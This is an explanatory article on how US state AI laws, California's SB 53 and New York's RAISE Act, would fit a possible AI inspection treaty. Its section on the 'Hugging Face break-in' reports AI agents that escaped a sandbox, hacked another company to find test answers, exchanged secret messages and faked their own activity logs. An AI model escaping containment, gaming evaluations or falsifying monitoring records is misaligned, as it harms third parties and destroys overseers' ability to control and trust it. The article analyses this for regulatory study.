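# State AI regulators in federal countries and the carrying out of an AI treaty

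## What would an AI treaty ask of one national authority, and why is that hard for a federation?

A federal country's constitution divides the power to make and enforce laws between a central government and constituent units, which the United States, India and Australia call states. State AI regulators are the offices in those units that supervise companies building or using artificial intelligence. They matter particularly in the United States, where state laws now impose the binding duties on frontier developers, the firms that train AI models using more than a set amount of computing (10^26 operations in the main American laws). California's law, SB 53, requires those firms to report serious incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), which mostly handles disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's law, the RAISE Act, assigns the work to an office in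 the Department of Financial Services (DFS), which supervises the state's banks and insurers.

Treaties, by contrast, bind countries. An arms-control treaty with inspections usually has each country name one body, its national authority, to deal with the international organisation that does the checking. Governments have not concluded such a treaty for advanced AI. People who propose one tend to start from the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which shows fairly precisely what a national authority would have to be able to do.

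### The chemical weapons model

The convention bans chemical weapons, but much of its routine business concerns peaceful industry. Many chemicals that have been used for weapons also have civilian uses, and a ban that covered only army depots would miss the factories that could supply a new arsenal. Member countries therefore declare their relevant plants each year, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, sends inspectors to check. The model is attractive for AI because there, too, private firms hold the dangerous capacity, use it mostly for harmless ends, and guard the details as trade secrets.

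Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets out what each party must do at home. The OPCW explains that a party must adopt the "necessary measures" within its own legal structures and inform the organisation of them. Each party must also designate or establish a National Authority as the focal point for dealings with the organisation and the other parties. The measures must include criminal laws that forbid people and companies on the party's territory, and its nationals abroad, from doing anything the convention forbids the party to do. *Information About the Convention*, by India's National Authority, also lists cooperation on legal assistance, safety and the environment as duties.

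The article lets each party decide how to set up its laws and national authority. It refers to each party's "constitutional processes", so a parliament may pass one statute or several, and the authority may be a ministry, a committee or a small liaison office. The guidance in the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) is a list of good practices, open to revision, rather than a template for the office.

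Suppose a British factory makes phosgene, which armies used as a weapon in the First World War and which now goes into polyurethane foam. If the factory makes more than 30 tonnes a year, the Chemical Weapons Convention's threshold for that class of chemical, it must be included in the national declaration. According to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *The UK Chemical Weapons Convention National Authority*, a unit called the UK National Authority collects such figures from all the sites under the Chemical Weapons Act 1996, and the country submits the combined declaration to the OPCW in The Hague every year. If the factory makes more than 200 tonnes, the OPCW may choose to inspect it. The OPCW gives notice to the British government, not to the company, at least 120 hours ahead for a plant of this class.

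The national authority also coordinates the inspection visit. Every inspection team enters India at Delhi, and the country has 12 hours from the team's arrival to bring it to the site, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. The authority coordinates the escort officers who handle reception, customs clearance and travel. The company never becomes a party to the treaty. It owes its duties under domestic law to its own government, which owes treaty duties to the other parties.

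### Five functions

A legal text in the Indian Kanoon database lists the tasks India proposed to give its authority: collecting data, meeting the declaration obligations, negotiating facility agreements (the ground rules for visits to a particular site), coordinating inspections, protecting confidential information, and checking declarations for accuracy and completeness. These administrative jobs depend on the legal power to make a firm cooperate, and they come with a duty to explain failures to the other parties. All of this can be grouped into five functions. The AI column below is a guess at what negotiators would want, since no agreed text specifies it.

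| Function | Under the chemical convention | A likely counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Collect declarations | Yearly figures from plants that make or use listed chemicals | Large training runs, large data centres, critical safety incidents |
| Compel firms | Criminal law against forbidden activity; a legal duty to supply data | Power to demand records, halt a forbidden training run and punish false returns |
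| Admit inspectors | Entry, transport and escorts at short notice | Entry to data centres and laboratories; access to logs and staff |
| Protect what firms hand over | Secrecy rules for firm, authority and inspectorate | Secrecy rules for model weights, security designs and research methods |
| Answer for breaches | Explanations and remedies that the country owes to other parties | The same |

An authority needs the power to compel firms if it is to collect full declarations. A firm with something to hide has no reason to volunteer it, and an office without legal powers can only forward what it receives. In 2003, six years after the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force, its members adopted an action plan on Article VII because many of them still had no adequate law, having found it easier to name an authority than to equip it.

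Confidential information would probably be harder to protect for AI than for chemicals. A thief gains little from a tonnage figure for phosgene, but anyone who copies the file containing a trained model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can run the model. A frontier developer will want to know which officials, in which government, can see what it hands over, and which secrecy law binds them.

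Article VII requires a focal point, but it does not require a single office to hold all five functions. The United States divides its work under the chemical convention among several federal departments. A federation could therefore join an AI treaty without abolishing its state regulators, but someone would still have to coordinate the offices that share the work. An authority that vouches for a declaration needs a legal right to the information behind it, and an inspector who arrives at a data centre needs someone there with the power to admit them.

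### Why the treaty binds the country as a whole

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets the general rules for treaties. Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law "as justification for its failure to perform a treaty", in the text held by the Institute for Human Rights and Development in Africa (IHRDA). The one exception, in Article 46, applies when a country joined the treaty in manifest violation of a fundamental domestic rule on who may conclude treaties. Once a country has properly joined, it cannot be excused because its constitution leaves a subject to the states. Article 29 adds that a treaty binds each party in respect of its entire territory unless a different intention appears. This qualification lets negotiators include a federal clause, which softens or adapts the duties of federal countries in matters their states control. Without one, the treaty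 applies throughout the federation, even in those matters.

Under Article 4 of the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001, the conduct of any organ of a country is the country's own act, whether the organ belongs to the central government or to a territorial unit. ("State" in the title means a country.) The Commission is a body of legal experts that the United Nations set up to codify international law. Its articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments widely treat this rule as customary law, which binds countries through settled practice. So if a state office loses a report, international law treats the country as having lost it. A private developer's secret training run, however, does not become the country's act merely because the developer has its servers there. The country is responsible for its own failure if it promised, for example,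 to forbid or declare such runs and did not.

The LaGrand case between Germany and the United States illustrates the rule. Arizona police arrested two German brothers, Karl and Walter LaGrand, for murder, and the authorities did not tell them of their treaty right to contact a German consulate. Arizona executed Karl in February 1999. In March the International Court of Justice ordered the United States to do everything it could to delay Walter's execution, and said that Arizona's governor was obliged to comply with the country's international commitments. Arizona executed Walter the same day. In 2001 the court found the United States, not Arizona, in breach.

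The United States signed the Vienna Convention in 1970 but never joined it, because the Senate has not given its consent. The State Department nonetheless regards many of the convention's provisions as customary law, which binds the United States anyway, though there is room for argument over particular articles. American conduct in LaGrand suggests that the United States accepts responsibility for its states, since it conceded that the failure to inform the brothers was an American breach and apologised to Germany.

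Penalties also apply to the country that joined the treaty, not to its provinces or states. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, if a party fails to correct a problem, the other members may restrict or suspend its rights and, in grave cases, bring the matter to the United Nations.

All of these rules concern liability between countries and leave the division of power within each country unchanged. If California caused the United States to breach the treaty, the federal government could not use that as a defense, and the breach would give it no new authority over California. This is hard for a federation because its national government may have to answer for a failure that it lacked the power or information to prevent.

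### Federal power, state power and preemption

A country with one central legislature can close the gap with a single law. In the United Kingdom, the Chemical Weapons Act 1996 gave the responsible department its powers throughout the country. In the United States, the federal government and each of the fifty states have their own legislature, officials and courts, and in many fields both levels of government may regulate the same company. Where valid federal law conflicts with state law, the federal law prevails, which lawyers call preemption.

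How much state law a federal statute overrides depends on what Congress writes. Suppose the statute gave frontier developers ten days to report a critical safety incident, while one state allowed five days and another twenty. Under floor preemption, the federal rule is a minimum, so it overrides the twenty-day rule but the stricter five-day rule survives. Under ceiling preemption, the federal rule is also a maximum, so ten days applies everywhere. Congress could go further and bar state rules in a field without creating any federal duty to replace them. Reports to the state office would then stop, and no federal office would receive them.

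That last possibility matters for a treaty because preemption only removes law. A national authority needs somebody to collect, compel and protect, and a statute that displaces state regulators provides nobody to do this unless that statute or another creates a federal duty and a federal office to enforce it. The argument for ceiling preemption on the ground that treaties need "one voice" is therefore incomplete without an account of which office would speak and what powers it would have.

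Under the anti-commandeering rule in American constitutional law, the federal government also may not order state legislatures or officials to carry out a federal programme, so it cannot instruct Cal OES to act as the treaty's collecting agent in California. It can place duties directly on firms, or offer states money and ask for their help. A federation with a different constitution might allow such an order, so the difficulty varies from one federal country to the next.

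### AI treaty-making in December 2026

No treaty in force in early December 2026 provides for international inspection of AI firms. The Council of Europe's 2024 AI convention relies on each party's own oversight and on reports between the parties.

The talks that matter most for frontier developers, those between the United States and China, have not yet produced a treaty. After a summit in Washington in September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both official texts, which match closely except that the White House writes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term, where Beijing writes "AI". Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which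 incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result for AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), was an understanding that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement after the talks included the understanding. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained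 how anyone would monitor compliance. The two presidents expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where tariffs seem likely to take up much of the time.

Nothing here obliges either country to declare a training run or receive an inspector, but the incident channel already poses a small version of the problem for a federation. The US government must know of a serious incident at a Californian laboratory before it can warn China, and the binding duty to report comes from a state law that sends the report to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES).

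At the United Nations, attention to AI has grown much faster than agreement on it. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), published by the Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of the 194 national statements at the General Assembly's opening debate in September mentioned AI, up from five statements four years earlier. That same week, the Security Council held its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump has since said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, VOA reported.

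Votes in November showed this division. On the 25th, a General Assembly committee approved a draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, over American and European Union objections. It was a modest text on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI and development, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), and Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. The vote therefore reflects distrust of the forum at least as much as views on regulating AI. In Geneva, separate talks on autonomous weapons ended with a decision to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. Seven countries had wanted to open negotiations on a rule book, and the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that activists blamed Russia and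 the United States for blocking stronger language. Those talks concern weapons and would not cover frontier developers' laboratories in any case.

China has built its own forum, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which began in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, according to *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026). The article also describes a UN scientific panel of 40 experts that started a three-year term in February. The panel assesses evidence but has no inspectors.

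Private drafters have gone further than governments. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that argues for halting the race to superintelligence, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, track the specialised chips that training requires, and legally prohibit dangerous research. Each element depends on domestic law. A cap binds a company only if a statute imposes it, chip tracking needs a register and the legal power to require entries in it, and a ban on research needs penalties that a court can impose. In the United States, Congress, the state legislatures or both could in principle pass much of that law.

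## What must AI developers report to California's Office of Emergency Services?

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first American law to make frontier developers report to a government office. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety plan, follow it and report certain events, but the law sets no safety standard and requires no licence to train or release a model.

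*Trust but Verify*, a 2026 Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi, Scott Singer and eleven others, explains the thinking. Companies hold much of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. A treaty would depend heavily on this checking, but SB 53 provides little of it.

### Who reports, and what

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a firm becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a general-purpose model that it intends to take past the 10^26 threshold. The count includes later training that adjusts an existing model, so a firm can cross the threshold by training an older model further. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that,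 the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether lawmakers should update these definitions.

| Document | Who owes it | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical safety incident report | Every frontier developer | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Urgent notice | Every frontier developer | Within 24 hours, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An "appropriate" authority, such as the police |
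| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Transparency report | Every frontier developer, with more detail from large ones | On or before release of a new model | The public |
| Frontier AI framework (the safety plan) | Large developers | Review at least yearly; changes published within 30 days | The public |

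SB 53 does not require developers to register or to tell Cal OES that they have started a training run, so it would not supply the list of large runs that an AI treaty would probably need. Developers may redact parts of their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. They must keep the full versions for five years, but the Act does not require them to show them to Cal OES.

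The internal-use summaries come closest to a regular treaty declaration. Developers often run a new model inside the company before releasing it, and a dangerous model could do harm at that stage, when outsiders may not know that it exists. Large developers must therefore send Cal OES a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" arising from internal use every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" if they tell the office in writing. The developer writes the summary, and SB 53 gives Cal OES no right to see the assessment behind it. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this arrangement among the late changes to the bill, which had previously required public disclosure of the internal-use assessments.

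### Four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

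Two of the four depend on the phrase "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or acting without meaningful human oversight in either a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

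These definitions leave out events that a treaty partner would want to know about. A foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the most capable model in California, and the developer would not have to report it to Cal OES unless someone was hurt or a catastrophe followed.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, had described a broader range of reportable incidents. His 2025 press release on the California State Senate site gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples and did not mention injury. The late amendments narrowed certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm", according to the same legislative analysis, and reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The Act's chapter on whistleblowers still uses a wider definition, under which stolen weights count as a critical safety incident if the theft causes damage to property.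 But that chapter protects employees who raise concerns and does not widen the company's duty to report.

### The two clocks

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. New York's law sets a shorter deadline. The report must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report later.

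If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. That authority may be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction. It need not be Cal OES, so the office California chose to collect incident reports could learn of the most urgent incidents after the police do.

The rule also gives less early warning than it appears to, because it covers only critical safety incidents, and three of the four kinds require that harm has already occurred. If a model escaped its developer's control and was about to injure someone for the first time, the 24-hour duty would apply only if the model's behaviour also met the definition of deception.

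### What Cal OES can do with a report

Cal OES must review the reports that developers send and may review those from the public. Cal OES and the Attorney General may pass incident reports to the Legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. Before doing so, they must "strongly consider" any risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity or national security.

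SB 53 allows Cal OES to pass reports to the federal government but does not require it to. If the United States had promised to warn China about a certain kind of incident, Cal OES could receive a report of one and not forward it without violating the Act. The permission covers only incident reports and whistleblowers' reports. The Act does not expressly provide for sharing the internal-use summaries with the federal government, although they are the more regular source of information, and it does not mention any foreign government or international body as a recipient.

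The secrecy rules are fairly strong. The incident reports, internal-use summaries and whistleblowers' reports are all exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets citizens request government documents. Cal OES must limit access to the internal-use material to staff with a specific need to know. From 1 January 2027, it must also give the Legislature and the governor a yearly report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. Because there are only a handful of frontier developers, the report may have to leave out most of the detail to keep them anonymous.

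Cal OES cannot punish anyone under SB 53. Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, and only against large developers. The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and can reach $1 million per violation. It applies to large developers that fail to report an incident, make a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or break their own safety plan. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but SB 53 sets no penalty for failing to do so.

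SB 53 also gives Cal OES no power to enter a laboratory, demand documents, question staff or stop a training run. Of the things a national authority would need to do, the office can collect some information and protect it. The power to compel belongs to the Attorney General, and SB 53 gives no California official the power to inspect.

### Why an emergency-services office?

An earlier version of the bill sent incident reports to the Attorney General. A July analysis from the California State Assembly (2025) says the reporting mechanism was meant to ensure that officials tracked severe events and dealt with them in time. By September the bill sent the reports to Cal OES instead, and a second analysis from the California State Assembly gave the same reason in nearly the same words. That reason fits Cal OES better, because an emergency office coordinates the people who respond to an event, while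 an attorney general's office builds legal cases, often long afterward. Legislators may also have thought that firms would write more candidly to an office that cannot sue them, though the Attorney General's power to pass reports on implies that he sees them too.

Developers and members of the public file reports through a secure portal, which Cal OES lists on the page of its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. That placement suits reports of hacking and stolen weights better than reports of a model that helps someone make a pathogen. The page doesn't include the number of reports received, a staffing figure or any regulations under the Act. Ziosi and her co-authors list how to triage incident information among the choices that California still has to make well. One of those co-authors has since joined Cal OES, which is a small sign that the office is hiring people who know the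 field.

### Accepting a federal report instead

One clause of SB 53 would allow a federal reporting system to take over from California's without any preemption. It works as follows.

Cal OES may adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for California's reporting rules. The federal text must set standards for reporting critical safety incidents that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's, and it must be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. It need not require reports to California. A developer that wants to use the substitute declares this to Cal OES. Meeting the federal standard then counts as meeting California's rules, and failing to meet it violates California law. The arrangement ends if the developer withdraws its declaration or if Cal OES revokes the regulation, which it must do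 once the federal text no longer qualifies.

If Congress created a federal office to carry out an AI treaty, California could use this clause to let developers report incidents to that office alone. The state's Attorney General could still sue a large developer that failed to report. But California might no longer see the reports, because the clause does not require the federal office to share them. The clause also covers only incident reports, so developers would still have to send Cal OES the internal-use summaries required by a different part of the Act.

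Cal OES has had little to designate so far. No federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents, according to the governor's September statement in Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Guidance could also qualify, and a federal bill that defines incidents more broadly could in principle supply a binding rule.

### A test: the Hugging Face break-in

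KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an internal test that OpenAI was running in July 2026 to measure how well its models could hack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from attacking computers and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service for fetching software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models and data, because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face recorded more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had traced it to its own testing.

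The first and third kinds of incident, stolen weights and loss of control, count under SB 53 only if someone is killed or injured. No public account describes a death or injury, so neither kind would apply here, whatever the agents took. This holds even though OpenAI had lost control of its models in any ordinary sense.

The break-in was too small to count as the second kind, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The agents' conduct matches the definition well, since they carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and evaded their developer's control. But nothing published suggests that the break-in hurt anyone or caused close to a billion dollars of damage.

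Deception is harder to rule out, and press accounts of the law tend to pass over it. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026, Mission Local) reports that METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log looks very much like a deceptive technique for subverting monitoring. The law makes an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, but OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. KQED reads the exception more broadly, as covering the kind of evaluation that OpenAI was running, which would rule deception out.

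On that reading the exception does not apply, and the case depends on whether the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Act gives no method for measuring the increase. OpenAI could argue that agents hunting for test answers put nobody's life in danger. But agents that can break into another company and falsify the record of their own activity seem more likely to cause a catastrophe than agents that cannot, so the break-in was at least arguably reportable.

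Cal OES disagreed. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, deputy director of its Homeland Security Division, said the hack "did not meet the threshold". He spoke before METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, published their findings late that month, so he may not have known about the faked logs. A spokesperson later defended the law's narrow scope, telling Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

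It is not publicly known whether OpenAI reported the break-in to Cal OES anyway. KQED reports that the company told Bloomberg it had been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities, but KQED does not name them. Developers also have a reason not to report less serious incidents voluntarily, because the exemption from public records law covers reports of critical safety incidents and might not cover other reports. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

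A duty to report would not have made this event public any sooner. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July, while a 15-day deadline counted from 21 July would have fallen on 5 August. But OpenAI has acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May, and a wider definition of incidents could have required a report then.

### The Attorney General's response

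After the break-in, the state got its information by other means. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation, and his office announced an investigative subpoena at the start of October, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Reuters' *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks* also mentions a coalition of attorneys general from 15 states, led by Iowa's, seeking information about the hack, and an industry-wide inquiry by the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer-protection agency.

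On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. He wants a court order making the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The main claims, that OpenAI created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law, rest on laws that apply to businesses generally. Bonta is seeking penalties of $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), far below SB 53's ceiling of $1 million. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

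Bonta called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents" in a statement carried by CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. That count is an allegation by one side in a lawsuit, but if it is roughly right, narrow definitions are keeping many incidents out of Cal OES's files. OpenAI itself called in August for amendments to strengthen SB 53, according to Chen's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* (2026) explains that the company proposed that developers monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to get around other companies' security.

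### Outside checkers, and a third California office

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws on outside checks of AI systems. They give new work to the state's Government Operations Agency rather than to Cal OES. SB 813 creates a framework for "independent verification organizations", private bodies with the expertise to assess AI models. A California State Assembly committee analysis calls them "effectively super-auditors", able to judge whether a model goes beyond minimum compliance. The framework is voluntary, according to a press release from the bill's author, Jerry McNerney. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

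On 18 September the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) required the agency to publish the application criteria for verification organisations by 1 May 2027 and finish key work on the auditor registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). An AI treaty might eventually use such bodies to check declarations, since they would have technical skills that Cal OES may lack. Developers can currently refuse them access, but in the same order the Governor asked the agency to study whether the state should require large developers to have one on site.

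The order also asked for a definition of critical safety incidents that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The agency's recommendations, written in consultation with Cal OES and four outside experts, came out in November. They would cut the reporting window from 15 days to 48 hours and make more kinds of incidents reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Under the recommendations, the state would also license the verification organisations and might assign them to companies. A METR staff member had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories that hire them.

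Other proposals would give California powers that a national authority might need. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes powers to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and to cap the use of AI to design more capable AI. According to an Anadolu Agency report summarised in UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, verification organisations would pass their unredacted findings to state regulators, and Cal OES would investigate after every shutdown order. A developer could challenge an order in court, but the order would take effect at once.

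None of this is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Newsom has asked Congress and President Trump to adopt California's framework, or at least to use it as "a floor, not a ceiling".

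## How do the New York and Illinois laws differ from California's?

New York and Illinois based their frontier AI laws, which take effect on 1 January 2027, on California's. Both use the same thresholds and four kinds of critical safety incident as California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes New York's and California's required safety plans and transparency reports as identical. The laws differ mainly in which office receives the reports, how soon, and what that office may do with them. These differences would matter a good deal to a national authority that hoped to rely on state offices.

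### How New York's reports ended up with a financial regulator

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December on condition that lawmakers would amend it, as the law firm Davis Polk explains. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). They repealed and replaced the December text.

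The December text was stricter. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to CounselStack's copy. Neither California's law nor the amended RAISE Act has such a safety standard. The December list of reportable incidents also included theft of model weights and unauthorised access to them, according to a summary in the National Law Review. Such a theft did not have to hurt anyone, because the definition covered occurrences of critical harm "or increased risk thereof", according to JD Supra. The December text also protected employees who reported dangers. The amended Act has no section on whistleblowers, so employees would have to rely on the state's general labour law.

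Under the December text, developers would have reported to the Attorney General and to the Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services, New York's closest equivalent of Cal OES. The amended Act sends the reports to a new office inside DFS. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* attributes the change to a wish to align with California. That explains why the Attorney General no longer receives the reports, but not why a financial regulator does, since the December text already named an emergency agency, as California's law does.

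DFS was probably also attractive for its reputation for aggressive cybersecurity enforcement, which the law firm Jones Walker notes, and for its experience in charging an industry for its own supervision. Banks and insurers already pay much of its budget. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* lists an office funded by developers' fees among the features that go beyond California's law.

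The new body is the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* reports that in September 2026 Hochul announced its first full-time employee, Marc Gilman, deputy director for the RAISE Act. DFS staff who know cybersecurity and technology regulation were already working on the law. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budget includes $10.4 million for computer systems and a team, but that the administration had not said how large the office would be.

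DIGIT will also have a technical partner. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes a new $55 million centre at Binghamton University that will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety plans. But the Act does not give the centre a right to see a model, so the centre will depend on developers' cooperation.

### A register of large developers

California's SB 53 does not require developers to register, but New York bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of DIGIT's costs. The section, reproduced in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, gives DIGIT no express power to refuse a statement because a model is dangerous, although the filing requirement resembles a licence.

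The statement must include the company's names and addresses, three contact people and its main owners. A privately held company must name everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it or did in the previous five years. A publicly traded company only has to name anyone who owns at least half of it, and most large listed companies have no such owner. Companies must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of a model changes or the information changes materially.

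The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and companies have until 1 January to register. DIGIT must publish a list of those that have filed. A national authority could use the list to see which companies to approach, and their contact people must answer inquiries from "other governmental entities" as well as from DIGIT. The list would not show which models the companies are training, but the Act lets DIGIT decide what else the statement must contain, so the office could in principle ask about large training runs.

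Developers pay for DIGIT in "pro rata shares", a term the Act does not define. If ten companies split the $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1 million, a small sum for a business that takes in more than $500 million a year.

### Deadlines and sharing

Developers in New York must report a critical safety incident to DIGIT within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form "a reasonable belief" that one has. A developer therefore cannot delay the deadline by keeping its investigation open. New York's separate 24-hour rule for imminent danger is the same as California's.

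Large developers must also send DIGIT the same quarterly internal-use summaries that Cal OES receives. They need DIGIT's agreement to use a different schedule, whereas under California's law they only have to inform Cal OES. DFS guidance sets the deadline at 30 days after the end of each calendar quarter, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A summary for January to March 2027 would be due by 30 April.

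DIGIT has more freedom than Cal OES to share this material. It may send both incident reports and internal-use summaries to "other governmental entities", while SB 53 does not expressly let Cal OES share the summaries with the federal government. The New York wording clearly covers the federal government and other states. It might also cover a foreign government, though a court could well decide that the legislature meant only American bodies. DIGIT decides whether to share, and the federal government gains no right to the reports. In deciding, DIGIT may take "legal or regulatory obligations" into account, which could include duties under a treaty's implementing statute.

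New York's choice of its Department of Financial Services (DFS) may make it easier for states to share confidential reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange them securely through an existing platform for financial regulators.

The reports are exempt from New York's public records law, even after DIGIT passes them to another agency. But a federal agency would apply federal records law to its own copy, so an implementing statute would need its own secrecy rule. The New York exemption also seems to contain a drafting error. It refers to internal-use reports under section 1421, but the duty to send them is in section 1422. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature intended, though a frontier developer's lawyers may prefer a correction.

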